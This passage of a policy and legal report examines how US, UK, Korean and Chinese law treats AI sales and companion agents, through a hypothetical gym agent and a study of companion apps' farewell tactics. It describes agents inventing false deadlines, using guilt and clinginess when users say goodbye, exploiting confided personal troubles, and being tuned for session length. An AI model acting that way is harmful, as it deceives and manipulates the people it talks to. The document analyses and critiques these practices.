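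Under this policy, Mia might have to add "we based this offer on your visits and payment history" to a discount. The member would learn more about how Mia uses her file from that than from "I'm an AI." But the duty would cover only the price, so Mia could still use the member's divorce to choose its arguments without telling her.

The FTC concedes that Congress has not given it authority to prohibit personalised pricing "in all circumstances", according to InfoLawGroup's *The Price Is Right, Just Not the Same for Everyone* (2026). The trade group NetChoice wants the FTC to withdraw even the disclosure policy, citing a lack of evidence of a widespread problem, according to MediaPost's *NetChoice To FTC* (2026). Both FTC proposals set out how the agency reads existing law, so neither would create new legal duties, even in final form.

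### Persuasion without a falsehood

Now suppose that everything Mia says is true. Late on the 28th, it reminds the member that she joined after a hard year, that she once called training the only hour of the day that belonged to her, and that a membership costs less than $10 a week. It offers a real discount with a real deadline. It chose each of these points because it judged from her file that they would probably work.

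This is hard to call deceptive, because every statement is true and the member knows that the gym wants to keep her. The FTC could argue that Mia omitted a material fact by not disclosing that it had picked the argument and the hour to suit her weaknesses. But sellers have never had to explain why they chose one true argument over another, and a court would probably hesitate to impose that duty here.

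An unfairness claim does not require a falsehood, so it looks more promising at first. Substantial injury may not be the main obstacle, because the FTC has long accepted that a small harm to many people can be substantial. The FTC could therefore add up the small losses of 10,000 members, which the European Commission's reading of the AI Act's ban seems not to allow. But the FTC ordinarily excludes emotional harm, so it would have to base the case on financial losses.

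The FTC would also have to show that the money was a loss. A member who stays and starts training again got what she paid for, while one who keeps paying but never comes back did not, though she may have valued having the option to go. The chain could settle much of this by running an experiment that gave some members a plain offer and others a pitch based on their personal history. If the second group stayed longer but visited no more often than the first, the FTC would have decent evidence of injury.

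Avoidability is the hardest part to prove, because the member can ignore Mia, wait before deciding or cancel the next morning. In the Amazon and Epic cases, the FTC could argue that people did not know they were buying something, or that the company made it hard to cancel. Here the price is clear and the member can cancel without obstruction.

The FTC's pricing proposal suggests one way around this. ArentFox Schiff's *Personalized Pricing Raises the Stakes for Ad Practices and Consumer Privacy* describes the FTC's argument that consumers cannot avoid a higher personalized price if the seller conceals that it is personalized. By the same reasoning, a member cannot guard against pressure tailored to her secrets if she doesn't know that Mia is using them. But the comparison is loose, because someone who sees a secretly raised price does not know that others pay less, while the member knows exactly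 what she will pay and can refuse.

Another way is to reinterpret the test's injury and avoidability requirements within an "antidomination" framework, as the legal scholar Herrine proposes. Such a framework, concerned with one side's power over the other, would presumably give more weight to what Mia knows about the member and less to the $40. Courts have not adopted it, and the chain would say that Congress chose a test of costs and benefits.

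### The argument for leaving it lawful

Truthful persuasion often helps consumers, which is a good reason not to ban it just because it works. A member who is short of money may not know that she can pause her membership, and a message timed for the end of the month reaches her when that information is most useful. ICLE stresses that advertising informs consumers and helps them compare products, and that overbroad enforcement can lead companies to tell people less. If the chain risked a lawsuit whenever Mia used a personal fact, its safest course would be to send every member the same message, even those who would be better off on a different plan.

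It is also hard to say where a ban would begin. Most people would see nothing wrong with a human trainer who remembers a member's bad year and talks her out of quitting. Effectiveness alone can't be the test, because the most effective argument may be a true and relevant fact. And the First Amendment protects truthful commercial speech, so a state or federal ban would have to be narrow and rest on evidence of real harm.

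The FTC has its own reasons for caution. In 1978 it proposed limits on television advertising of sugary foods to children. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) recounts that the *Washington Post* mocked the idea as the work of a "national nanny" and Congress cut back the agency's powers. In a 2003 paper on the FTC's website, Howard Beales, then head of its consumer protection bureau, wrote that the agency had misused the unfairness doctrine in the 1970s to legislate against whatever it thought contrary to public policy. The agency almost entirely avoided the doctrine in the 1990s.

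ICLE goes further and argues that an unfairness case over misleading chatbot answers would treat speech itself as the injury. This is a serious objection to policing a chatbot's political opinions, ICLE's main concern, but it is much weaker for Mia because a sales pitch is commercial speech and the alleged injury is a monthly charge.

ICLE also relies on competition, since people can switch to another chatbot if they dislike the answers. Competition might also discipline a gym that keeps members against their better judgement, but only if they can leave. Mia is most persuasive when a member tries to leave, and it may have learned its best arguments from what the member told it in confidence. A rule against using health information or personal troubles in retention offers would still allow most truthful selling, and an investigator could check the logs for violations.

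In 2010, Congress went beyond deception and unfairness for financial products and also banned "abusive" practices, which include taking unreasonable advantage of a consumer's inability to protect her own interests. A lender could violate this ban if its agent timed its offers for nights when a borrower was most vulnerable, but the ban does not cover non-financial products such as gym memberships.

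## What limits apply to agents designed to hold people's attention?

By September 2026, twelve American states had passed laws on companion chatbots. Most of these laws forbid particular ways of keeping a user in the conversation, even if the chatbot says nothing false, but those bans are written to protect people under 18. Adults mostly get a notice that they are talking to an AI, and some protection if they mention suicide.

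### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied what happens when users try to leave a companion app. In logs from three chat services, between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations contained a farewell such as "gtg" or "talk to you later", and longer conversations were more likely to contain one.

The researchers first audited six popular apps. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four rounds of messages with a companion and then say goodbye, 200 times on each app. On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies used guilt, pressure or another emotional tactic. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, is a wellness app that operates as a public benefit corporation. None of its replies used these tactics, which shows that a friendly chatbot can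 be built without them.

An experiment then tested whether the tactics work. In it, 1,161 American adults talked for 15 minutes to a companion called Jessie, which ran on GPT-4, and then said goodbye. When Jessie wished them a peaceful day, they stayed on average for another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages. When it replied "But before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. They stayed for 42 seconds after a guilt appeal ("I exist solely for you, remember?") and 63 seconds after a message that described Jessie grabbing them by the arm.

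The paper's headline figure is up to 14 times more engagement, but the multiple is so large partly because people who got a polite goodbye did almost nothing afterwards. The most effective message added 82 seconds to the conversation. Participants talked to Jessie only once and were paid to take part, so the experiment can't show whether such messages build a habit over months.

The study by De Freitas and colleagues does give good evidence that people weren't staying for pleasure, because enjoyment did not explain the extra engagement under any tactic. Curiosity explained it for the teaser about "one more thing", while the other tactics worked partly by making people angry enough to answer back. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had replied after the manipulative message. In 75% of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave, and in 43% the reply was polite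 or otherwise softened.

In a follow-up with 1,160 people, the teaser worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. It therefore doesn't require a long friendship, so an ordinary sales chatbot could use it too.

Competition may discourage the cruder tactics. When another 1,137 people read the messages, the needy and coercive ones made them more inclined to quit the app and warn others about it, but the teaser did not. A company that watched its ratings would therefore have reason to replace needy and coercive messages with teasers.

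### Which chatbots the laws cover

The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year. Twelve states have passed laws, and *Chatbot Laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) sorts them into three groups by how they define what they cover.

Laws in Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any publicly available AI service that mainly simulates human conversation. California, Connecticut and Washington define the chatbots they cover by what they can do. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) covers chatbots that give "adaptive, human-like responses" and are "able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". Georgia, Hawaii, New York, Oregon and Rhode Island cover only chatbots designed to simulate a lasting relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted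 questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. Lawyers don't fully agree on this grouping. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) place Connecticut among the states with the broadest wording in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*.

| State | Chatbots covered | Repeat notice for adults | In force | Remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Able to sustain a relationship | No | 1 January 2026; new rules for children mostly from 1 July 2027 | Private suits for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater; separate remedies for children |
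| Colorado | Conversational AI generally | Every three hours | 1 January 2027 | $5,000 per violation, counting each output |
| Connecticut | Able to sustain a relationship | Every three hours | 1 January 2027 | Up to $5,000 per wilful violation |
| Georgia | Designed for a relationship | Every three hours | 1 July 2027 | $10,000 per knowing violation, counting each day and user |
| Hawaii | Designed for a relationship | No | 2026, on signing | $500 to $10,000 per violation, counting each day |
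| Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska | Conversational AI generally | No | 1 July 2027 | Damages or penalties from $1,000 per violation, up to $500,000 per operator |
| New York | Designed for a relationship; almost any generative chatbot under the 2026 law | Every three hours | 5 November 2025; 2026 law from 1 January 2027 | Up to $15,000 a day; up to $25,000 per violation of the 2026 law |
| Oregon | Designed for a relationship | No | 1 January 2027 | Private suits for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
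| Rhode Island | Designed for a relationship | Every three hours | 1 January 2027 | Up to $15,000 a day |
| Washington | Able to sustain a relationship | Every three hours | 1 January 2027 | Up to $7,500 per violation; private suits |

A general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT simulates conversation, so the four broadest laws cover it. It probably also counts as a companion in California and Washington, because it can remember users and talk to them like a friend if they want it to. Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison Chart Chatbot Laws* (2026) notes that the wording of those two states' laws may even cover tutoring tools. Oregon's law applies only when there are signs of an actual relationship, so it may not cover an assistant that discusses feelings only when the user raises them.

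Most of the states exempt customer-service bots, but Georgia and Washington withdraw the exemption from bots that behave like companions.

### Notices for everybody

All twelve laws require chatbots to identify themselves as AI, though most require it only where a reasonable person might think the chatbot was human. Colorado, Georgia, New York, Rhode Island and Washington require the notice in every case. Those five states and Connecticut also require chatbots to repeat it every three hours while a user keeps talking. Someone who talks to a companion chatbot for half an hour every night would never get that reminder.

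A reminder that the agent is an AI would probably do little against the tactics it uses when people say goodbye. Everyone in the experiment with Jessie knew from the start that it was an AI, and many still answered it politely.

All the laws also require a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide or self-harm, such as referring them to a crisis line. In Washington and Connecticut, operators must take reasonable measures to stop a companion from claiming to be human, even to adults.

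### Techniques the states ban for minors

Of the twelve states, all but Rhode Island now restrict human-like behaviour or engagement tactics when the user is a minor. In Colorado, Hawaii, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska, the engagement rules mainly target unpredictable rewards, such as points and badges. Washington, New York and California go much further in regulating what a chatbot may say.

Washington's law applies if the operator knows that a user is a minor or directs the chatbot to minors. The operator must take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques", meaning those that make the chatbot start or prolong an emotional relationship with the user. The law gives eight examples:

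- prompting the user to return for emotional support or companionship
- excessive praise meant to build attachment or prolong use
- imitating a romantic partnership
- simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user wants to leave
- encouraging isolation from family and friends, or exclusive reliance on the chatbot
- encouraging secrecy from parents or other trusted adults
- discouraging breaks
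- asking for gifts or purchases as though the relationship depended on them

The example about leaving describes Jessie's "Please don't leave, I need you!" almost exactly. But the teaser contains no distress, guilt or loneliness. Washington could argue that the teaser discourages users from taking a break, or that it is an unlisted manipulative technique, since the eight items are only examples. The list most clearly bans tactics that users already dislike, and the teaser, which held users longest, is the tactic it covers least clearly.

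Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law on 28 October 2026, LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051-B* (2026) bans twelve "unsafe AI companion features" for under-18s. A chatbot may not suggest that it is human or has emotions, claim a personal relationship, offer opinions or emotional appeals of its own, flatter the user, or bring up her emotions unprompted. It may not use health information or personal matters she disclosed in an earlier session or more than twelve hours before. The other banned features involve self-harm, secrecy, sexual material, deception about the chatbot's nature, and putting engagement ahead of safety guardrails. The attorney general can add further features that simulate companionship, so New York could address the teaser by regulation.

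Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) pointed out that California's first companion law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), had no comparable limits on manipulative engagement. Governor Gavin Newsom signed a second law, *SB 1119* (2026, text on GovBuddy), on 10 September 2026. From 1 July 2027, operators that let children use their chatbots must take reasonable measures to prevent fourteen kinds of behaviour, including encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support or claiming a special understanding of the child.

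SB 1119 also sets limits on engagement that don't require anyone to judge what a chatbot says. By default, a child can use a companion chatbot for one hour at a time and two hours a day. Push notifications are off, and so is memory of earlier conversations, with some exceptions possible from the age of 16. Only a parent can change these settings. A teaser may still keep a child talking after she says goodbye, but only until the hour is up. An inspector can check a time limit with a test account and a clock, which is much easier than deciding whether a message was manipulative.

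California's new act appears to contain a drafting mistake. It delays its new rules for known minors until July 2027 but doesn't delay the deletion of the old ones, which include break reminders and measures against sexual content. As written, it seems to leave California with neither set of rules from January to July 2027.

### When does encouragement become flattery?

Washington restricts "excessive praise designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use". California restricts "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context". New York bans outputs that "engage in flattery or sycophancy", without defining either word.

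The difference shows if a 16-year-old tells a companion chatbot that she has just run five kilometres for the first time.

| Reply | Washington | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Five kilometres without stopping. Last month you managed two." | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful as praise, but the chatbot may not be allowed to remember last month |
| "Great run! I'm so proud of you." | Probably lawful | Proportionate praise, but it implies that the chatbot has emotions | Banned, because it suggests a human emotion |
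| "You're the most gifted runner I've ever met. Don't stop talking to me now!" | Banned if meant to build attachment or prolong use, as the second sentence suggests | Banned | Banned |

The middle reply is what a kind teacher would say. In New York and probably California, the claim to be proud is the problem, not the praise. "Great run!" would be safe in all three states if courts read "flattery" in its ordinary sense of excessive or insincere praise.

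Sycophancy is harder to define, because simply agreeing can be sycophantic. If the girl asks whether her weak essay is good, a chatbot that calls it strong is being sycophantic, but one that first praises its only good paragraph may just be tactful. LaCasse quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, who finds it "unclear where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins."

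Washington's reference to design makes a company's training records important. If a company trained its chatbot using a score that rose with session length, it would struggle to deny that it designed the chatbot's praise to prolong use. A company that never measured session length could more easily attribute the same praise to the underlying model's tendencies.

New York's law also leaves companies less room for error. Washington and California require reasonable measures, whereas New York bans features that produce flattery "at any point" in a conversation. No company can guarantee that a language model will never flatter anyone, so some will probably block minors. The Business Council of New York State warned in May that the bill would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*.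 The ban is also more vulnerable to a free-speech challenge than a notice requirement, because it restricts what a chatbot may say.

California's test seems the most workable of the three. It allows warmth and doesn't require proof of what the company intended, and a court can apply it by reading the conversation.

### Who can sue

In New York, only the attorney general can enforce the ban. A court can order the company to pay penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, repay money, and destroy unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it.

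SB 1119 lets public prosecutors seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A child who suffers actual harm can also sue, but emotional harm must amount to serious distress and financial harm must exceed $1,000. Washington makes a violation of its law an unfair practice under the state's Consumer Protection Act. Private plaintiffs under that act must show an injury to their business or property, so a teenager whose only harm was lost sleep probably can't sue.

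Oregon's remedy fits the harm better. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that people can sue from 1 January 2027 for statutory damages of $1,000 per violation. A fixed sum matters here because the harm from a guilt trip is hard to value in money. If a court counted each prohibited message separately, an operator whose companion chatbot begged a child to stay once an evening for thirty evenings would owe $30,000.

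### Is Mia a companion?

Suppose a gym chain uses an AI agent, Mia, for what it considers customer service. Mia texts a member every day to ask how training went and whether her knee is better. It stores fourteen months of her answers, and she has begun to tell it about her evenings.

In Washington, Mia fits the definition of a companion because it can sustain a relationship, so the chain would need the customer-service exemption. That exemption covers a bot used only for purposes such as customer service, if it "does not sustain a relationship across multiple interactions and generate outputs" likely to elicit emotional responses. The wording leaves unclear whether a bot loses the exemption by doing either of these things or only by doing both. The exemption for smart speakers uses "or" in the same place, which suggests that "and" here means both. Mia probably does both anyway, and selling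 protein powder may not count as customer service.

Whether the narrower laws, such as Oregon's, apply could depend on whether a single sentence in the daily text asks about emotions. "How are you feeling since the divorce?" does, unlike "Did you make it to the gym?" The chain could probably stay outside these laws by rewriting the check-ins. In Colorado, the exception for commerce-related assistance may protect it.

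New York's 2026 law is the hardest to avoid. It covers any generative AI that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", and exempts a customer-service bot only if the bot can't respond on other topics. Mia will talk about anything, so she isn't exempt. The chain must also use an approved method to establish that a member is an adult before Mia may use any of the banned features with her, and a date of birth typed into a form isn't enough. Until the chain has done that, Mia may not flatter a 45-year-old member or bring up the divorce that the member mentioned last month.

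That protection ends once the chain has checked her age. Washington's law would also do little for an adult member. The chain would have to give her regular notices, stop Mia from claiming to be human and prepare for messages about self-harm, but Mia could still answer her request to cancel with "I'd miss our chats." If she were 17, the chain would have to take reasonable measures against that message, because it would know her age and the message simulates a feeling of abandonment. The law's examples mention ending a conversation or deleting an account, not cancelling a gym membership, but they aren't exhaustive.

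### What protects adults

Adults depend mainly on general consumer law for protection, and several states are now testing how far that law applies. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and spend more time with it. They also accuse the company of misleading consumers about safety and not adequately disclosing known risks.

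According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states say ChatGPT then abused this trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping users plan violent attacks. OpenAI replied that its protections for young people, such as parental controls and break reminders, lead the industry, and that "no system can be perfect". Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that the suits followed Meta's $18 billion settlement of claims over children's safety, so the states have reason to think such litigation works.

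Of the eight states, only Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska have companion laws, and those don't start until July 2027. If the states won on the design of ChatGPT, they would show that ordinary consumer law can limit engagement tactics for users of any age. Deception is easier to prove, because a court can compare what OpenAI said about safety with what it knew, than a claim that agreeableness is itself unfair, since many users like it and can close the window. Even if the states won on every claim, the case might not settle whether a companion may lawfully make an adult feel guilty for logging off, because the alleged injuries include suicide and violence.

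Florida's lawsuit, filed in June, focuses more on attention. According to Shanley's *Florida sues Open AI, Sam Altman*, the state argues that OpenAI built ChatGPT to act as a "friend, ally, collaborator, or even romantic partner" to increase engagement and subscription revenue. New York and California are leading a separate investigation. ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users* reports that New York has subpoenaed documents on user engagement and retention. These could show whether the company treated longer use as a goal or merely as a result of making a product people liked.

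Some adults will also benefit from the rules for children. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that a California operator must either determine every user's age or apply the protections for minors to everyone. If an operator applies them to everyone, its adult users would also get a companion that doesn't flatter them excessively or discourage them from taking breaks. Adults who prove their age to other operators lose those protections, although proving their age doesn't make them better at resisting guilt appeals.

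There are good reasons not to extend all twelve of New York's bans to adults. Many adults want an affectionate companion, and the bans would remove much of what they want. De Freitas and colleagues also cite earlier work in which companions relieved loneliness. But the people whom Jessie kept talking were all adults, most of those who answered repeated that they wanted to leave, and enjoyment didn't explain why they stayed. A rule that a companion must accept a clear goodbye from users of any age would not restrict affection. Regulators could test compliance as the researchers did, by saying goodbye a few hundred times and reading the replies.

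## What do the United Kingdom, South Korea and China require?

Since July 2026, China has required companion chatbots to end the conversation when a user of any age asks to leave. South Korea mainly requires businesses to disclose that a service uses AI. The United Kingdom has no general law on AI disclosure and applies its ordinary consumer law to AI agents.

| | United Kingdom | South Korea | China |
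|---|---|---|---|
| Main rule | Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 | AI Basic Act | Interim measures on human-like AI interaction |
| In force | April 2025 (unfair selling) | 22 January 2026 | 15 July 2026 |
| When people must learn that it is AI | When knowing might affect their decisions | Before they use a service that runs on generative AI, unless this is apparent | Whenever the service offers continuous emotional interaction |
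| Limits on persuasion | Bans on misleading and aggressive selling | None in this act | Bans on psychological manipulation, fostering dependence and obstructing exit |
| Main enforcer | Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) | Ministry of Science and ICT | Cyberspace Administration of China, with other agencies |
| Maximum fine | 10% of worldwide turnover | 30 million won (about $20,000) | 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) |

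### The United Kingdom: old rules, stronger enforcement

The UK's 2024 act bans misleading and aggressive selling in much the same terms as the EU's UCPD, because it replaced the British regulations that had implemented the directive. Mia's false midnight deadline is therefore unlawful in both the UK and the EU.

The two now differ in enforcement. Since April 2025, the CMA has been able to decide that a trader broke consumer law and fine it without going to court. HSF Kramer's *CMA focus on agentic AI and impact on consumers* (2026) notes that these powers cover the actions of AI agents in the same way as those of people. A small gym chain with a turnover of 20 million euros could face a fine of up to 2 million euros, more than the EU's AI Act would allow for either a missing notice or banned manipulation.

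The CMA published its guidance on AI agents in March 2026. The guidance is not legally binding (RPC, *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, 2026), but it shows what the authority expects.

The CMA's test for disclosure is whether knowing about the AI might affect people's decisions. A seller could cite the experiments on AI labels to argue that it often wouldn't, but that argument is much weaker for telephone sales, where Luo and colleagues found that a bot lost most of its sales when it was disclosed as a bot. The decision also has to be a commercial one, such as buying or cancelling. A member who would not have shared her diagnosis if she had known that Mia was software has a good reason to want a notice, but that reason may not count under consumer law.

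On steering, the CMA tells businesses to make sure discounts are genuine, label paid endorsements properly, and not let their agents make it difficult for customers to exercise their rights. An agent can also mislead by leaving out information, which would include the commission on Mia's protein powder. The guidance doesn't discuss emotional pressure or sales pitches based on a customer's personal troubles. To stop those, the CMA would have to rely on the act's general ban on aggressive practices, and would face the same difficulties of proof as in the EU.

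The CMA's firmest position is that a business is responsible for its agent as it would be for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A gym that rented a finished agent, for example, could not blame the vendor if the agent gave customers a false deadline. The CMA expects the business to test the agent before using it, have someone with suitable experience read its exchanges regularly, and correct it quickly when something goes wrong.

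In November 2025 the CMA opened its first investigations under the new powers, into online pricing at eight companies. It examined whether one of them, Gold's Gym, left a joining fee out of its advertised price, and whether time-limited sales of home goods ended when advertised. None of these cases concerned an AI agent, but investigators can also check whether a deadline an agent gave in a chat was real.

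### South Korea: a notice, and little else

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires a business to tell users in advance if a product or service runs on generative AI or on "high-impact" AI, a category for sensitive uses such as hiring and loan screening. Selling gym memberships is not a high-impact use, but Mia is generative AI because it writes its own messages.

South Korea's act applies to companies that build AI and to those that offer services using another company's AI. *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* (이, 2026), a lawyer's column, gives the typical example of an online shop that runs its customer chatbot on an outside language model. The act thus avoids a gap in the EU's Article 50(1), which binds only providers. A Korean gym that rented an agent and renamed it "Anna from reception" would probably have to give the notice itself. The act also applies to companies abroad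 if their activities affect users there.

Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) lists two exceptions to the notice requirement. A business does not have to give notice if the use of AI is apparent, for instance from the product's name or on-screen text, or if it uses the AI only for its own internal work.

The ministry's guidelines allow a business to put the advance notice in its terms of service or contract, which the European Commission considers insufficient. A separate duty to label AI output is more useful to a customer in a chat. Shin & Kim explain that a chat service can meet this duty with a notice at the start, a permanent logo in the chat window, or a line on the screen such as "the AI model generates real-time data". The European Commission would probably consider that last wording too technical.

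The Korean rules are stricter when people can't easily distinguish an artificial voice from a real one. The business must then give a notice that users can clearly recognise, taking account of their age and physical abilities. The rule covers artificial sound generally, so it should apply to Mia's telephone voice even though the voice doesn't copy an actual person. The EU's similar duty on deepfakes would cover her voice only if the phrase "existing persons" is read broadly.

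A business that fails to give the advance notice risks a fine of up to 30 million won. If the output lacks a label, the ministry can order the business to add one. But the ministry has promised a grace period of at least a year, during which it will investigate only in exceptional cases, such as loss of life or human rights violations. A gym that doesn't identify its sales agent is therefore unlikely to face a penalty before late January 2027, and officials have said they may extend the period, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*.

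Companies are still unsure what to do. A newspaper report by 조 (2026), *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*, says the ministry's help desk had received 461 online queries by September, 212 of them about transparency. A bill in committee would divide the labelling duties between the companies that develop AI models and those that use them. Liability for agents is another problem. In November, a lawyer quoted in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) criticised the lack of adequate procedures for deciding who is responsible and compensating victims when an AI acting on its own causes harm.

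South Korea's AI Basic Act has no equivalent of the EU's ban on manipulation. Once Mia has identified itself, nothing in the act stops it from inventing a deadline or making a member feel guilty. Some limits come from the country's e-commerce law, which has banned six kinds of online dark pattern since February 2025. These include obstructing cancellation and repeatedly asking a customer to change a choice she has already made. An agent that answers every request to cancel with another offer does both. But the legislature had pop-up windows in mind when it described repeated requests, so a seller could dispute whether the ban covers conversation.

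### China: rules about the relationship

The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies issued final rules on 10 April 2026, which took effect on 15 July. The rules cover services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to offer the public continuous emotional interaction.

The December 2025 draft by the Cyberspace Administration, 国家互联网信息办公室 (2025), covered any human-like AI that interacted emotionally with people. The final version adds the requirement that this interaction be "continuous". It also excludes customer service, work assistants and educational tools, provided that they don't involve such interaction.

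Providers must take effective steps to show users that they are dealing with an AI and not a person. They must remind users to watch their time after every two hours of continuous use, compared with three hours in the American states that require repeat notices. If a provider notices that a user is becoming dependent or addicted, it must prominently remind the user that the content comes from an AI.

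Four further rules limit what the service may do to users of any age. The full Japanese translation by a Tokyo law firm, シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), shows that providers may not:

- indulge users so excessively that they become emotionally dependent or addicted and their real relationships suffer
- use psychological manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that damage their lawful interests
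- make it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence
- obstruct a user who asks to leave, for example by continuing the conversation

The exit rule covers almost exactly the messages that De Freitas and colleagues tested on adults. In China a provider would break the rule by sending the teaser about "one more thing" after a user asks to log out, because the teaser continues the conversation. Washington State's list for minors may not cover that teaser. It is still unclear whether a casual "gtg" counts as a request to log out. The measures mention on-screen controls, voice commands and typed keywords, and a provider could argue that it only has to recognise the keywords it has chosen.

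China's ban on manipulation is broader than the EU's in one important respect, because it requires damage to the user's interests but not *significant* harm. Ninety euros in unwanted fees might be enough. The ban is also much vaguer, because officials have to decide which decisions are "unreasonable". The same article requires these services to respect "socialist core values" and forbids a long list of political content. Companies can't easily predict how officials will apply it, and a law this open-ended would be hard to defend in a country whose courts protect commercial speech.

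The most unusual rule covers the goals the company built the service to achieve. Under this rule, a training score that rose with the length of each conversation could be evidence of a violation even if every message looked harmless.

These protections require a provider to watch users closely enough to notice extreme emotional swings and signs of dependence. If a user is in danger of self-harm or is suffering a serious financial loss, the provider must step in and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. The information used to protect a lonely user could also help an agent sell to that user. The measures reduce this risk somewhat by requiring separate consent before a provider trains a model on sensitive personal information from conversations, but they don't stop the agent from using it in its next message.

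For violations that other laws don't already punish, the fines are small. They range from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan if a provider refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious, and reach 200,000 yuan if the violation harms someone's life or health. The authorities can also order the provider to stop the service, which would cost a popular app far more. They don't have to wait for a complaint. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), providers must submit a safety assessment when they launch a service, and app stores must check for one before listing it.

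董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, argue that China's measures need to define their key concepts better and make clearer which companies they regulate. They also find the present categories of vulnerability too crude and want the rules to recognise vulnerability due to a person's mental state. That would help a recently divorced adult who is neither young nor old.

These measures do not cover an ordinary selling agent, but other Chinese rules do. Older rules require labels on synthetic content. According to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), rules on recommendation algorithms from 2022 forbid unreasonable price differences based on a consumer's preferences or buying habits, and require an option to switch off personalised recommendations. If Mia offered its 25% discount only to members whose files showed they were about to leave, the chain would have to explain why that difference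 was reasonable. It probably could, because many businesses offer discounts to keep departing customers.

### What each country would require of Mia

Suppose the gym chain also has clubs in Manchester, Seoul and Shanghai. Late on the 28th, a member in each city writes that she thinks she should cancel. Mia, which has never said it is an AI, offers a discount and falsely claims that it ends at midnight. When the member says she is going to bed, Mia replies, "I'd miss our chats."

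In Manchester, the deadline is the chain's main problem. The CMA could fine the chain for it without going to court or proving significant harm. Mia's silence about being an AI may also be unlawful, depending on whether it affected the member's decision. One sentimental message would probably not amount to aggressive selling, but several might.

In Seoul, the missing notice is the clearest violation, but the chain is unlikely to be fined for it during the grace period. The AI Basic Act doesn't cover the false deadline or the sentimental message, though the deadline could still be unlawful under South Korea's consumer law.

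In Shanghai, Mia's duties depend almost entirely on what it texts members between sales. If Mia only answers questions about memberships, it is customer service. If it asks a member every evening how she is coping and she has begun to confide in it, the chain is probably offering continuous emotional interaction. Mia would then have to identify itself, could not use the member's loneliness to manipulate her into staying, and would have to stop once she asked to end the chat. Her membership would continue, because the exit rule covers only the conversation. The chain could avoid the measures by making Mia less friendly. It might also avoid them by running Mia from abroad, since Latham & Watkins think it unlikely that the measures cover providers outside China.

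China limits the persuasion of adults most directly, but its limits cover only agents that form a relationship with them. Most sales agents don't, and the UK's approach is stronger for those because it covers every sales conversation and carries a fine large enough to matter. It is weaker on emotional pressure, which the CMA has to judge under a general test of aggressive selling. China's exit rule would be easy to add to UK law because it requires only that the agent stop when the customer tells it to.

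## What protects a consumer whose own agent does the buying?

A consumer can also use her own software agent to deal with a seller like Mia. The agent doesn't get tired late at night or have a divorce that Mia could bring up. Busch presumes that such agents are immune to shaming and emotional advertising, and perhaps less susceptible to nagging and countdown timers, but he calls this benefit "plausible but unproven".

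Delegating also brings new risks. The agent may favour whoever pays the company that made it, and a seller may influence the agent in ways its user never sees. The DFA proposal has detailed rules for agents with paying partners, but it covers sellers that manipulate somebody else's agent in much less detail.

### What Articles 26 and 27 would require

Article 3 of the proposal defines an "automated system" as software that can act and make decisions with legal effects for its user, such as concluding a contract, without needing human intervention. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), by lawyers at William Fry, gives the example of software that reorders household supplies unprompted. The software doesn't have to be AI. Dolejš reports that the definition is independent of the one in the AI Act, so the law firm Bristows thinks it may include simple shopping tools that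 follow fixed rules. An agent still counts if its user approves every purchase.

Article 26 applies to any trader that makes such a system available to consumers. That includes a shop with its own shopping assistant as well as a company whose agent buys from many shops, but not financial services. The trader must provide settings that are easy to find and understand. When a consumer first uses the agent, she must actively choose one of three levels of autonomy:

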